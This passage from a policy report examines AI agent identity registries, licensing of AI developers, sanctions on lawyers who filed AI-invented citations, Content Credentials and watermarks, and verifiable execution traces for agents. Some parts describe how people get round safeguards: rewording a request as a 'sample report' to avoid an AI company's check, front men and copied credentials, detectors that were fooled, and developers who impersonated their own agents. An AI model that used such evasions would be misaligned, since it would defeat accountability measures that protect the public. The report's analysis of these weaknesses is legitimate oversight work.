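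He and colleagues propose a test for whether a country should let its government hold the names. They consider the arrangement defensible if people have more to fear from companies than from the state, and if courts actually restrain the authorities that can trace them. Where courts do not, the paper's answer is "do not deploy escrow here." He and colleagues decline to say whether China passes, saying this needs legal analysis beyond their expertise. The omission is notable because China has already built the system the paper is about.

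A government could spare private individuals by requiring identifiers only from the agents of businesses and public bodies. That would protect the family with the dentist, but also the man with the van. Chan and colleagues draw a better line by focusing any requirement on agents that make large payments or contact people. An agent that only searches for recipes could stay anonymous.

### Copies, false entries and borrowed names

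Unlike a person, an AI agent can be copied by anyone with access to its files. Otsuka and colleagues warn that hundreds of copies could present the same credential and overwhelm a vote or a rating system. Secure hardware can make copying harder, though not impossible. Chan and colleagues propose giving each new branch of a conversation its own ID with a link to its parent, but a user can break the link by pasting the old conversation into a new session. Hadfield and colleagues say that a registry must be able to track these links whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they don't specify how.

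Copying is less of a problem for liability. In the Chinese system, an agent's helpers can share its key, and a trace then cannot show which of them acted. But it still leads to the person who registered the agent, who is usually the person a victim wants to sue. A thief who copies someone else's credential is more worrying, because the trace would lead to an innocent owner. For this reason, Chan and colleagues say an ID should probably never be the only evidence.

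Principals can also make false declarations. The man with the van could enter "sell a well-maintained vehicle" as his agent's purpose. Google's Agent2Agent protocol has a similar weakness, since operators write the "Agent Card" that describes their agent and no third party confirms the contents. Chan and colleagues suggest regular audits of attributes. An audit could establish which model an agent uses, but an auditor who never sees the van cannot correct the stated purpose.

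The name may belong to a front man. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified people, as has happened with every earlier real-name system. Because their system checks a person's face only once, one paid volunteer could register any number of agents. Jeff Horwitz needed only $30 to rent a Facebook advertising account, and there is little reason to expect agent credentials to cost much more. The best reply is that police can question the front man, who may name whoever paid him. The Center can also cut off all of his agents at once, an advantage over platforms, which ban one account and wait for the next. However, He and colleagues have not settled how someone could appeal.

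### Agents outside the system

The most determined fraudsters might not register. Anyone can download an AI model and run an agent at home, without an AI company to issue an ID. Registration in China is also voluntary under current law. Chan and colleagues propose that services admit unidentified agents but limit what they can do, for example by restricting how many requests they can send. A phone company or bank could refuse them entirely.

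Strict rules also create problems. Otsuka and colleagues describe employees who set up useful agents without going through the IT department. If the company blocks these agents, the employees move them to places where nobody monitors them. Large firms can also afford staff to manage credentials, while hobbyists and small firms cannot, so a strict rule tends to sort agents by their owners' budgets rather than their honesty.

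Free and automatic IDs would ease this problem, and Chan and colleagues cite Let's Encrypt as a model. But Let's Encrypt could issue certificates cheaply because it checked little, and phishing sites obtained thousands of them. A registry likewise has to choose between making IDs available to everyone and verifying much about their holders.

A system like this can spread slowly even when the law requires it. Five years after most American telephone carriers had to start signing calls, nearly half of the calls in TransNexus's data still arrived unsigned. While so many legitimate calls lack a signature, a carrier can hardly treat a missing one as evidence of fraud. The same would be true of a missing agent identifier for years.

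### What exists in late 2026

Companies have made the most progress with agents that work inside their own systems. Microsoft and Okta sell products that give each agent an identity and a record of its permissions, and the payments company Block combines existing standards to identify its own software. These companies are well ahead of most organisations. In a 2026 survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% let them share access keys.

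AI agents can now sign each request they send to a website using Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, can verify such signatures. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, the method identifies the platform that runs the agent. The signature therefore shows that a request came from ChatGPT, but not which user the agent is acting for.

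AIMS, another draft submitted to the IETF, would bind an agent's credentials to its human or corporate owner. The draft is at an early stage, and its security considerations section still read "TODO Security" when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026.

In July, Singapore's financial regulator and its industry partners published a model for checking an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action. The same month, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act. The bill would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated authority. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require companies to link their records, so it might not resolve the dispute over the shirt.

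NIST had already outlined a possible project on the subject in February, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how to identify agents, control and audit their actions, and prevent later denial of those actions. Identiverse's conference notice, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that NIST received more than 600 responses and plans a project to demonstrate the technology. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

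The first phase would cover agents that work inside organisations, where someone can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. Luitel notes that the February paper leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The first phase would therefore not cover the van seller's agent, which writes to strangers on behalf of a private individual.

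## Licensing AI operators, and what licensed professions show

An agent registry records who is behind an AI agent, but a licensing regulator can stop that person or company from operating by refusing or revoking their licence. It can also attach conditions to the licence. Doctors, pilots and lawyers already work under such licences. Since 2023, American politicians and researchers have suggested licensing AI developers too, and some AI companies have set up small licensing systems of their own.

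Most of these schemes examine applicants but pay little attention to what they later produce. American courts, by contrast, hold lawyers responsible for the contents of each document they file. Hundreds of lawyers have now filed documents citing court decisions that AI had invented, and their cases are an unusually good test of what a licence adds beyond identifying the person who holds it.

### Licences for developers

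In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to withdraw the licence. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, announced a framework for AI law that included a licensing regime (Inside Privacy, 2023), to be run by an independent body. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), companies developing sophisticated models or models for high-risk situations would have had to register. The body could also have audited companies seeking licences, according to Crowell & Moring, another law firm.

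An audit might catch a model that invents facts too often, but the auditors would not have read what each customer produced with it. The framework also focused on developers. The inspection company that invented its moisture readings only used somebody else's model, so it probably wouldn't have needed a licence. Congress never enacted the framework.

A month after the senators' announcement, Egan and Heim proposed an earlier check in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Training an advanced model takes a vast number of specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to make these companies identify their largest AI customers, keep records on them and report any that looked high-risk. The rules would apply above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust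 over time so that they covered only the most advanced developers.

The idea comes from banking, but a bank that knows its customer can also monitor the customer's transactions. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but much less of what people will later do with the finished model. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would not address every AI risk. It would miss cheap deception such as the Biden robocall, whose cloned voice cost $150 and needed nothing close to a data centre.

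### Chips that people can use from anywhere

Know-your-customer checks on computing have since entered US export law, to keep advanced chips away from foreign armed forces and intelligence services. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would deny applications to export two AI chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to China, and began to judge each application separately. A customer can use a chip in a data centre from the other side of the world, so checking the buyer is not enough. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) therefore requires the company that ends up with the chips to have "rigorous" procedures for screening remote users.

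Exporters must describe those procedures in their applications. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must also list the intended remote users in certain countries, including China, Cuba and Belarus, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, describes a further condition on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that rents out the chips may not let weights trained on them go to a user not disclosed in the licence application, unless the department agrees. That condition covers something the chips produce, but it restricts only who receives it.

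The department can refuse further exports to a buyer that breaks its promises, but it can hardly retrieve chips already running in a foreign data centre. The House of Representatives has also voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips rented through the cloud, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a vendor's article.

### Showing ID to use a model

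In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring some business customers to verify their organisation before using its latest models through its developer interface. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that a developer would have to show a government photo ID from a permitted country and prove a link to one organisation. Avivah Litan, an analyst, told IT Brew (2025) that the check covered the organisation and not each user. Once one person has shown ID, colleagues or clients can work through the same account. OpenAI may then not know who is using its models, just as Lingo did not know who was behind the Biden calls it carried.

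OpenAI's checks on cybersecurity work are stricter. A model that can find a weakness in a bank's software is as useful to a thief as to the bank, so OpenAI restricts its most capable cybersecurity models to approved users. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says applicants must provide additional identification and explain how they will use the models professionally. Individuals must also show government ID and pass know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September 2026, they have had to log in with a passkey stored in hardware, which makes it much harder to use an approved account with a stolen password. Those who don't comply keep ChatGPT but lose the special access.

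Checking identity makes sense here because the harm depends heavily on who is asking. The same list of software flaws can help one person fix them and another break in. By contrast, an invented moisture reading is false no matter who sends it. OpenAI says it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse, and it combines them with its existing safeguards against dangerous requests.

As those safeguards suggest, AI companies have an advantage over regulators and chip exporters because their own systems process the instructions. The owner of the inspection company told the agent to make up readings, and an AI company checking for such instructions could have found this one. The owner could get around such a check fairly easily by asking for a "sample report" and deleting the word "sample". Honest customers might also object to an AI company reading their work for signs of lying.

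| Scheme | Whom it checks | Against what | What the authority or company can withdraw | Who examines outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Senate framework | Developers of advanced or high-risk models | Conditions set by an oversight body | The licence | Auditors might test a model, but not each customer's outputs |
| Egan and Heim's plan | Large customers of cloud companies | A computing threshold and signs of high risk | Access to rented chips, if the government acts on a report | Nobody |
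| January 2026 export rule | Chip buyers and their remote users | Prohibited users and uses | Permission for further exports | Nobody, though the rule limits who may receive model weights |
| OpenAI's organisation check | An organisation and its representative | Photo ID and a link to the organisation | Access to the latest models | Nobody as part of the check |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity access | Security professionals and companies | ID, professional purpose and, for individuals, account security | The special access | OpenAI's safeguards, which look for dangerous use |

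None of these schemes would require the inspection company to say that anyone had visited the house.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In American federal courts, a signature on a document is a statement about its contents. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one of a party's lawyers to sign every written filing, and people without a lawyer must sign their own. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless the party promptly fixes the omission (Richmond, 2025, *Rule 11 Signature Requirement*).

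By presenting the paper, the person certifies that it meets the rule's requirements to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" (rule text as reproduced by Counsel Stack). The paper must not have an improper purpose, such as harassing the other side. Its legal arguments must rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Its factual claims must have evidence behind them, or be likely to have it after further investigation, and its denials of the other side's claims need a similar basis.

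A Rule 11 signature, unlike a digital signature, commits the signer to having looked into what the document says. It doesn't guarantee that the document is true, since a lawyer can make a reasonable inquiry and still be wrong. But a lawyer who makes no inquiry breaks the rule, even if the mistake was innocent.

That makes misconduct much easier to prove, because a judge can ask the lawyer whether anyone looked up the cases. A lawyer who answers that the AI made them up is admitting that nobody did. The duty continues after filing, because the rule also covers a lawyer who later advocates the paper in court. A lawyer who learns that a citation is false cannot keep defending it.

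### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known test of this duty against AI-invented material came in Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Mata said that a metal serving cart had hurt his knee on a flight to New York, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. On 1 March 2023 his lawyers answered with a filing that cited helpful court decisions, many of which ChatGPT had invented.

Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how Steven Schwartz researched and wrote a filing for a federal court where he was not admitted to practise. Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed it because he was admitted there. LoDuca read the filing for flow and grammar but did not look at any of the cases it cited.

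Two weeks later the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the decisions. The judge could not find several either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz assembled extracts, which were also fake, and LoDuca signed the covering statement, apparently without asking him any questions. One of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, opens with the wrongful death of George Varghese and then turns to a flight missed by Anish Varghese. The clerk of the court that had supposedly issued it confirmed that it was not authentic. LoDuca had also got extra time by telling the judge that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away.

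Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that the rules "impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys to ensure the accuracy of their filings". He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had consciously avoided learning the truth. If they had confessed soon after the airline raised the problem, he wrote, the record would have looked "quite different". *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, lists a penalty of $5,000, which the two lawyers and their firm had to pay jointly. They also had to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

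Everyone in this case used a real identity, including LoDuca, the lawyer who signed. He let Schwartz, who had no right to appear in the court, submit work under his name, much as the owners of approved Facebook accounts rented them to strangers. Unlike those owners, LoDuca had to answer for what Schwartz wrote.

### Larger fines and a lost licence

Later penalties have been much heavier. In December 2025, Mark Clarke, a federal judge in Oregon, ordered two lawyers to pay about $110,000 in fines and the other side's legal fees, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Their client had sued her brothers for $12 million and control of the family winery. Her lawyers' three briefs contained 15 citations to nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. When the brothers' lawyers pointed this out, her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, removed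 the false material and refiled the argument. Clarke called this an attempted cover-up and permanently dismissed the suit.

Brigandi had no licence to practise in Oregon, so a Portland lawyer, Tim Murphy, served in a procedural role. Murphy said he had not written, reviewed or signed the briefs with the false citations, but he still had to pay $14,000. Clarke thought the client bore some responsibility, because the brothers had described her as the likely user of the AI and her lawyers offered no evidence against this. The AI's user was therefore probably someone without a law licence, while two licensed lawyers paid for failing to check its output.

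The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Cleveland lawyer Arleesha Wilson on 24 November 2026. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she cited four invented cases in a suit against the city. The city noticed about two weeks later. When the federal court told her to produce the four cases or explain why she couldn't, she submitted 1,395 pages of case law that did not contain them. At a hearing, she offered three different cases, some with slightly altered names, and did not admit to using AI until the judge asked.

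The federal court fined Wilson $7,500 in October 2025. She agreed to pay $250 a month, but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing the following March. She had other serious failings, including a malpractice judgment of $625,000, so the fake cases alone did not end her practice. The duty to check the document gave the federal court a reason to punish her, but she could ignore the fine, as Steve Kramer ignored his. Because she was licensed, she could also be suspended, and the suspension took effect whether or not she cooperated.

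Money has been hard to collect elsewhere too. In October 2026 a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who uncovered his false citations. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect from him directly.

In New York, Oregon and Ohio, lawyers' carelessness turned into something closer to deceit after an opponent complained. Judges set a deadline for producing the cited cases and watched what the lawyers did, so they did not have to guess at intentions from the false citations alone. Most people who receive a suspicious document have no power to demand such a response from the sender.

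### Deloitte's refund

Consultants write influential documents without a comparable duty. In 2025 the Australian government published a review of the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers on welfare. It had commissioned the review from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the review cited a nonexistent book under a colleague's name. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field.

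Rudge went on to find around 20 errors, including references to academic work that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. He considered the quotation especially serious because it misstated the law to a government relying on the report. After he alerted journalists, Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI language model and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The firm maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations.

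Deloitte's name was on the report from the beginning, and the government knew whom it had hired. The government still published the report without noticing the errors, which an outsider found because he knew the supposed author of a book that did not exist. The refund was a matter between the firm and its customer. Nobody at Deloitte had certified to a court or regulator that the references existed, and writing such a report requires no licence that anyone could suspend.

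A contract can still give a customer a good remedy. Even one instalment of that fee was probably larger than most fines judges have given lawyers for invented citations. But the jobseekers whose payments depended on the system had no contract with Deloitte, so they could not ask for anything back. A court, by contrast, can sanction a lawyer for a false filing even when the client is satisfied.

The publicity did not end the practice among large consultancies. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) reported that a study of AI published by KPMG, another large consultancy, contained numerous AI hallucinations.

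### Why invented citations keep appearing

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, had recorded 2,334 cases involving invented material in his database by late November 2026. Why are there so many, if lawyers know that judges will punish them and that they could lose their licences? Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observed that the problem had persisted despite court orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Some lawyers have been caught twice. Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026) reported that Raja Rajan could give no valid reason for failing to check his citations the second time, and had asked for a fine of $950.

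However, licensed lawyers were involved in only about a third of the cases, or more than 800 decisions, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Most of the others involve people representing themselves. Rule 11 also binds those people when they file in federal court, but they have no licence to lose. It is impossible to tell whether the licence explains the difference without knowing how many filings each group made with AI.

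The total is also small beside the number of lawsuits. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* put the federal total for the first quarter of 2026 at more than 225 cases. Federal district courts receive roughly 300,000 new civil cases a year, or 75,000 a quarter, so about three in every thousand would have led to a decision about AI-invented material. Charlotin includes a case only if a court addressed the problem, so his count omits invented citations that nobody noticed. He told Robert that he nevertheless doubts there are "that many cases, all things considered".

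The numbers appear to be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Some of this fall may disappear as Charlotin adds decisions that took time to reach him. His database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and late November. Judging by the quarterly figures, courts decided only about 700 of them in that period, so the rest must have been older.

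Sanctions may have contributed to the decline, but Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. He calls hallucination "mostly a technical issue". This makes it hard to use the figures as proof of deterrence, because an honest lawyer with a better model would make fewer mistakes even if no judge had fined anyone. Use of AI was growing at the same time. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 said they used it on the job, up from 80% a year earlier.

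Researchers offer a rough comparison, since they also put their names to their work but need no licence to publish. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented references. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. This shows how many invented references can get through when readers know the author's name but nobody has the job of checking. It can't show that scientists are more careless than lawyers, because Yin searched a huge collection systematically, while Charlotin counts only what courts discuss.

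Courts have an unusual advantage because the other side's lawyer is paid to find mistakes. In both the Avianca and Cleveland cases, finding them took about two weeks. Invented citations are also the easiest kind of legal falsehood to expose, because real decisions leave a public record. Hicks describes a free service that checks citations against a database of more than 18 million and flags those it cannot find. A court could run every filing through such a service, whoever signed it, and reject invented cases before anyone spent time on them.

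The service would not catch a lawyer misrepresenting a real case, as Wilson did with seven cases in the same brief. In Chicago, a court ordered a lawyer and a law firm to pay $59,500 after finding 14 misrepresented legal propositions in a brief for the city's housing authority, according to UIC Law Library. Someone has to read the cited decision to find such errors. Hicks warns that even the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions that a higher court has set aside, or concede points that the client did not need to. As models stop inventing cases, judges will probably have to focus more on errors like these, which look like ordinary legal argument.

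### Who gains from a licence

Licences also keep people out, and established firms may welcome that. When Altman asked the Senate for licensing, critics suspected that OpenAI could afford the lawyers and safety tests while a new competitor could not. Evidence from other trades gives their suspicion some support. A 2015 White House review of occupational licensing found that licences had raised prices by 3% to 16% in the studies it examined, and that most of the research did not find that they improved quality.

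A threshold like Egan and Heim's answers part of the objection because it would exempt small developers. But it would also exempt small operators who use AI to deceive people, and such deception takes few resources. Requiring a licence for everyone who uses AI at work would cover the inspection company, but also millions of florists and accountants who have done nothing wrong. Private checks can exclude people too. An honest developer still fails OpenAI's organisation check if their country is not on the permitted list.

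Only licensed lawyers may represent others in most American courts, which limits the supply of legal help and tends to raise its price. Hicks notes that people who represent themselves often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. Licensing may therefore be pushing some people towards tools that can produce fake case citations.

The duty to vouch for a document does not depend on a licence. Rule 11 applies to people with no legal training as well as to partners in large firms, and enforcing it has not required restrictions on the use of AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a more specific rule in one state, which now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". That requirement is hard to misunderstand, and complying with it costs a new law firm no more than an old one.

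A legislature could do the same for other documents on which strangers rely. For example, it might require a named person to certify in every home-inspection report that they visited the house on a stated date and took the photographs there. This would be easier to enforce than a general promise of accuracy, because inspectors may honestly disagree about the condition of a roof, whereas whether one of them visited the house is a matter of fact. Inventing a visit would then be a breach in itself, and people who relied on the report would not have to prove intent.

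A licence is worth adding where the documents matter enough and fines are easy to evade. Many American states already license home inspectors, so their boards could enforce such a rule without a new licence for AI. An inspection company's owner could close the company and register another, but the same person would still have to apply to the board. The owner could instead pay a licensed inspector to sign reports unread, as LoDuca signed Schwartz's filing, but that inspector would risk their own licence with every report.

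## Signed records of how an output was made

A home inspector who certifies that they visited a house and photographed its roof can support the claim with pictures signed by the camera. Content Credentials attach such evidence to photographs, videos and other files. A newer technique, proof of execution, attaches evidence that a stated AI model or program produced an output. Both apply to the output itself, which most checks on operators do not examine.

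### What a Content Credential contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the open standard behind Content Credentials, which are signed records of how an output was made. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other companies began the work in 2021. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera to support the standard, according to the survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe's editing programs and several AI image generators now write these records too.

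C2PA calls each statement in a record an assertion. One assertion might give the camera model, and another might state that someone cropped the picture or that AI generated it. A camera makes a record roughly as follows:

1. It writes its assertions about the picture.
2. It runs the picture through a hash function and stores the digest in a further assertion. This "hard binding" ties the record to one exact file.
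3. It draws up a claim, which lists the hash of every assertion.
4. It signs the claim with its private key.
5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and stores this in the file.

In symbols, let P be the picture, B the assertion that contains Hash(P), and A₁ to Aₙ the other assertions. The camera computes

C = (Hash(A₁), …, Hash(Aₙ), Hash(B))

S = Sign(d, Hash(C))

where C is the claim, d the private key and S the signature. If someone changes a pixel, Hash(P) no longer matches the digest in B. A forger who corrects B changes Hash(B), so the claim no longer matches. Correcting the claim breaks the signature, and only the holder of the key can make a new one.

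A checking tool looks for a manifest, tests the signature, and hashes the picture again to see whether the digests match. A trust list determines whose certificates the tool accepts.

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the current technical specification, bases trust on the signer's identity. The signer is often the company that made the camera or software, and the photographer may not appear at all. A Content Credential still depends on an identity check, but it attaches the result to one file.

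### One photograph and several edits

C2PA recommends making a new manifest at significant moments, such as when a camera takes a picture or someone exports it from an editing program. The new manifest can include the earlier one, so a history builds up. Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street:

| Event | What the record gains | What a viewer can find in a checking tool |
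|---|---|---|
| The camera takes the picture | Camera model, time and method of capture | The camera maker's signature and these details |
| An editor crops and brightens it | The two edits and the earlier record | The editing program's signature, the edits and perhaps a thumbnail of the original |
| A designer uses AI to remove a parked car | The use of AI and possibly the area it changed | A notice that AI altered the picture, and perhaps where |
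| Someone saves it in a program that doesn't support the standard | Nothing | No record, or a warning that the file and record don't match |

Signed records are very often lost. Taking a screenshot removes the record, and so does uploading the picture to most websites. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore treats a record as evidence when it is present and draws no conclusion when it is missing. Most genuine photographs have never had one, so viewers could have concluded very little from the absence of a record on the White House's altered arrest picture.

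### What the record does not establish

A valid result for Content Credentials means that the statements belong to the file and that nobody has changed them since the signer made them. The C2PA white paper (C2PA, 2025) explains that the credentials do not indicate whether the provenance data is true, that the data may be incomplete, and that the system is not a cure-all.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a research review, adds that the cryptography cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or prove that the scene is true. The signer can also record something false. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, warns that a manifest can pass every check and still contain arbitrary statements. For example, the owner of an ordinary PC can modify the program that writes the record.

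Some public descriptions of the technology overstate what it can do. In October 2026 the British government began a trial of Content Credentials on its own material. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* says people can use the credentials to confirm an item's official source and rule out misleading alterations. A tool can verify the source and list the edits the software recorded, but it cannot determine whether an edit is misleading.

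### The camera that signed a picture it hadn't taken

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Nikon promoted the service as increasing the credibility of images (Nikon, 2025). Just over a week later, Nikon confirmed that the camera could put a valid signature on an image it had not captured, a flaw discovered by the photographer Adam Horshack. Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

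Nikon suspended the service, apologised, and told users that it would invalidate the certificates it had already issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reproduces Nikon's email, which warned that existing credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers who had used the service lost their evidence too, because nobody could distinguish their signatures from improper ones.

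Revoking the certificates did not solve the problem, because the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one tool to change that default. Months later, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, reported that Adobe's tool still accepted the signature on an AI image from Horshack's camera. Another tool rejected it, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

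The standard makes these checks optional to protect privacy, since asking an authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues want to make the checks compulsory and propose a more private method. They also found that tools could display an altered time or location without warning the user. One picture from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

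They conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That seems right when a credential is the only evidence, though a newspaper can still use one if it also calls the photographer. They consider the idea promising and the underlying cryptography well tested. C2PA's January 2026 version included some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

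### Whether platforms keep and show the records

Most people see pictures on social media, where a credential helps only if the platform keeps it or uses it to add a label. In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials identifying it as AI-generated, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. Its article *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to open.

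A larger test that month also went badly. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, put up 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content made with theirs.

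Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The IPTC sets technical standards for news media and maintains an older kind of tag that can also mark an image as AI-generated. It looked into why the results varied and found that platforms differed in which marks they read.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Marks the platform read or missed |
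|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Read C2PA records but not IPTC tags |
| Pinterest | 67% | Read IPTC tags and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Labelled all of OpenAI's content but missed Meta's tags |
| TikTok | About 33% | Missed Meta's tags |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Appeared to read IPTC tags but not C2PA records |

Google and OpenAI both attach C2PA records but used different versions of the standard. Meta's tool used only the IPTC tag, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. The IPTC advises attaching both a C2PA record and an IPTC tag, which seems an easy fix.

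Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. TikTok has since also joined the steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect and display such records, as the next section covers.

All the content in these tests came from well-known companies that had promised to mark it, but someone planning to deceive people can choose a tool that leaves no mark. The audits therefore show how well platforms label content from cooperative users, and platforms probably do worse with deceptive content.

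### Watermarks and Microsoft's sixty combinations

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that software can detect. It often survives ordinary copying that would lose a manifest, but it can hold much less information. Many watermarks contain little more than a reference number, which *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends using to find a fuller record stored elsewhere. Visible marks, such as a logo in the corner, are easier to notice but easier to forge or remove.

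Watermarks work less well in text, especially short passages. They also require a detector, which the public may not have or be able to rely on. The Intercept, for example, found that Gemini gave contradictory answers about SynthID. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled all but one of them.

Young and colleagues examined how the methods work together on a hypothetical picture with a manifest, a watermark that points to a stored copy of the manifest, and a fingerprint. A fingerprint here is a digest that stays nearly the same after small changes to the picture, so a database can match similar pictures. Different kinds of damage or attack could produce 60 combinations of results from the three checks.

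Only 20 of these combinations gave high confidence. In each, either the file still had a valid manifest that matched it exactly, or the watermark led to a stored manifest that matched the file exactly. The combinations are not equally likely and most files have no record, so this does not mean that a third of pictures would pass. The requirement for an exact match also excludes many legitimate copies. If a platform compresses a photograph, the watermark may lead to the correct manifest but the hash will differ.

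An accurate label can also mislead. Someone could use AI to make a trivial change to a real photograph of a massacre, then cite the resulting "AI-modified" label as proof that the massacre never happened. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers the original and the area that changed. They also recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker clues to forensic investigators.

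Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has reason to defend the standard, but it openly describes the standard's weaknesses in the study. It concludes that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high confidence unless its signing process runs in secure hardware. Microsoft also assessed how the methods might reduce 14 kinds of harm, including fraud, harassment and disinformation, and expected little benefit from any method for some of them.

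### Proving which program ran

An AI agent's messages usually have no manifest, and whoever runs the agent can rewrite an answer before sending it. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. A signature from the agent's account would not have exposed them, because they controlled the account.

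VET stands for "verifiable execution traces". It treats an agent as a language model plus the tools it can use, and works as follows:

1. The operator publishes an Agent Identity Document. This lists the model, the tools, how the agent formats requests and reads replies, and how to verify each part. A hash of the document becomes the agent's ID, so swapping the model produces a new ID.
2. Each time the agent calls the model or a tool, its software collects proof of what it sent and what came back.
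3. The operator attaches these proofs to the agent's output.
4. The recipient's software checks the proofs, confirms that the requests and replies follow the document, and looks for the output among them.

Grigor and colleagues prove that the whole check is sound if each component's proof is sound. Let m be an output, π its proof and L the set of outputs that appear in genuine runs of the agent. For any cheating operator with realistic computing power,

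Pr[Verify(m, π) succeeds and m is not in L] ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ measures the strength of the cryptography, and negl(λ) shrinks extremely fast as λ grows. The operator therefore has almost no chance of passing off its own text as the agent's.

The document can specify a different type of proof for each component:

| Type of proof | How it works | What the recipient must trust | Approximate running time |
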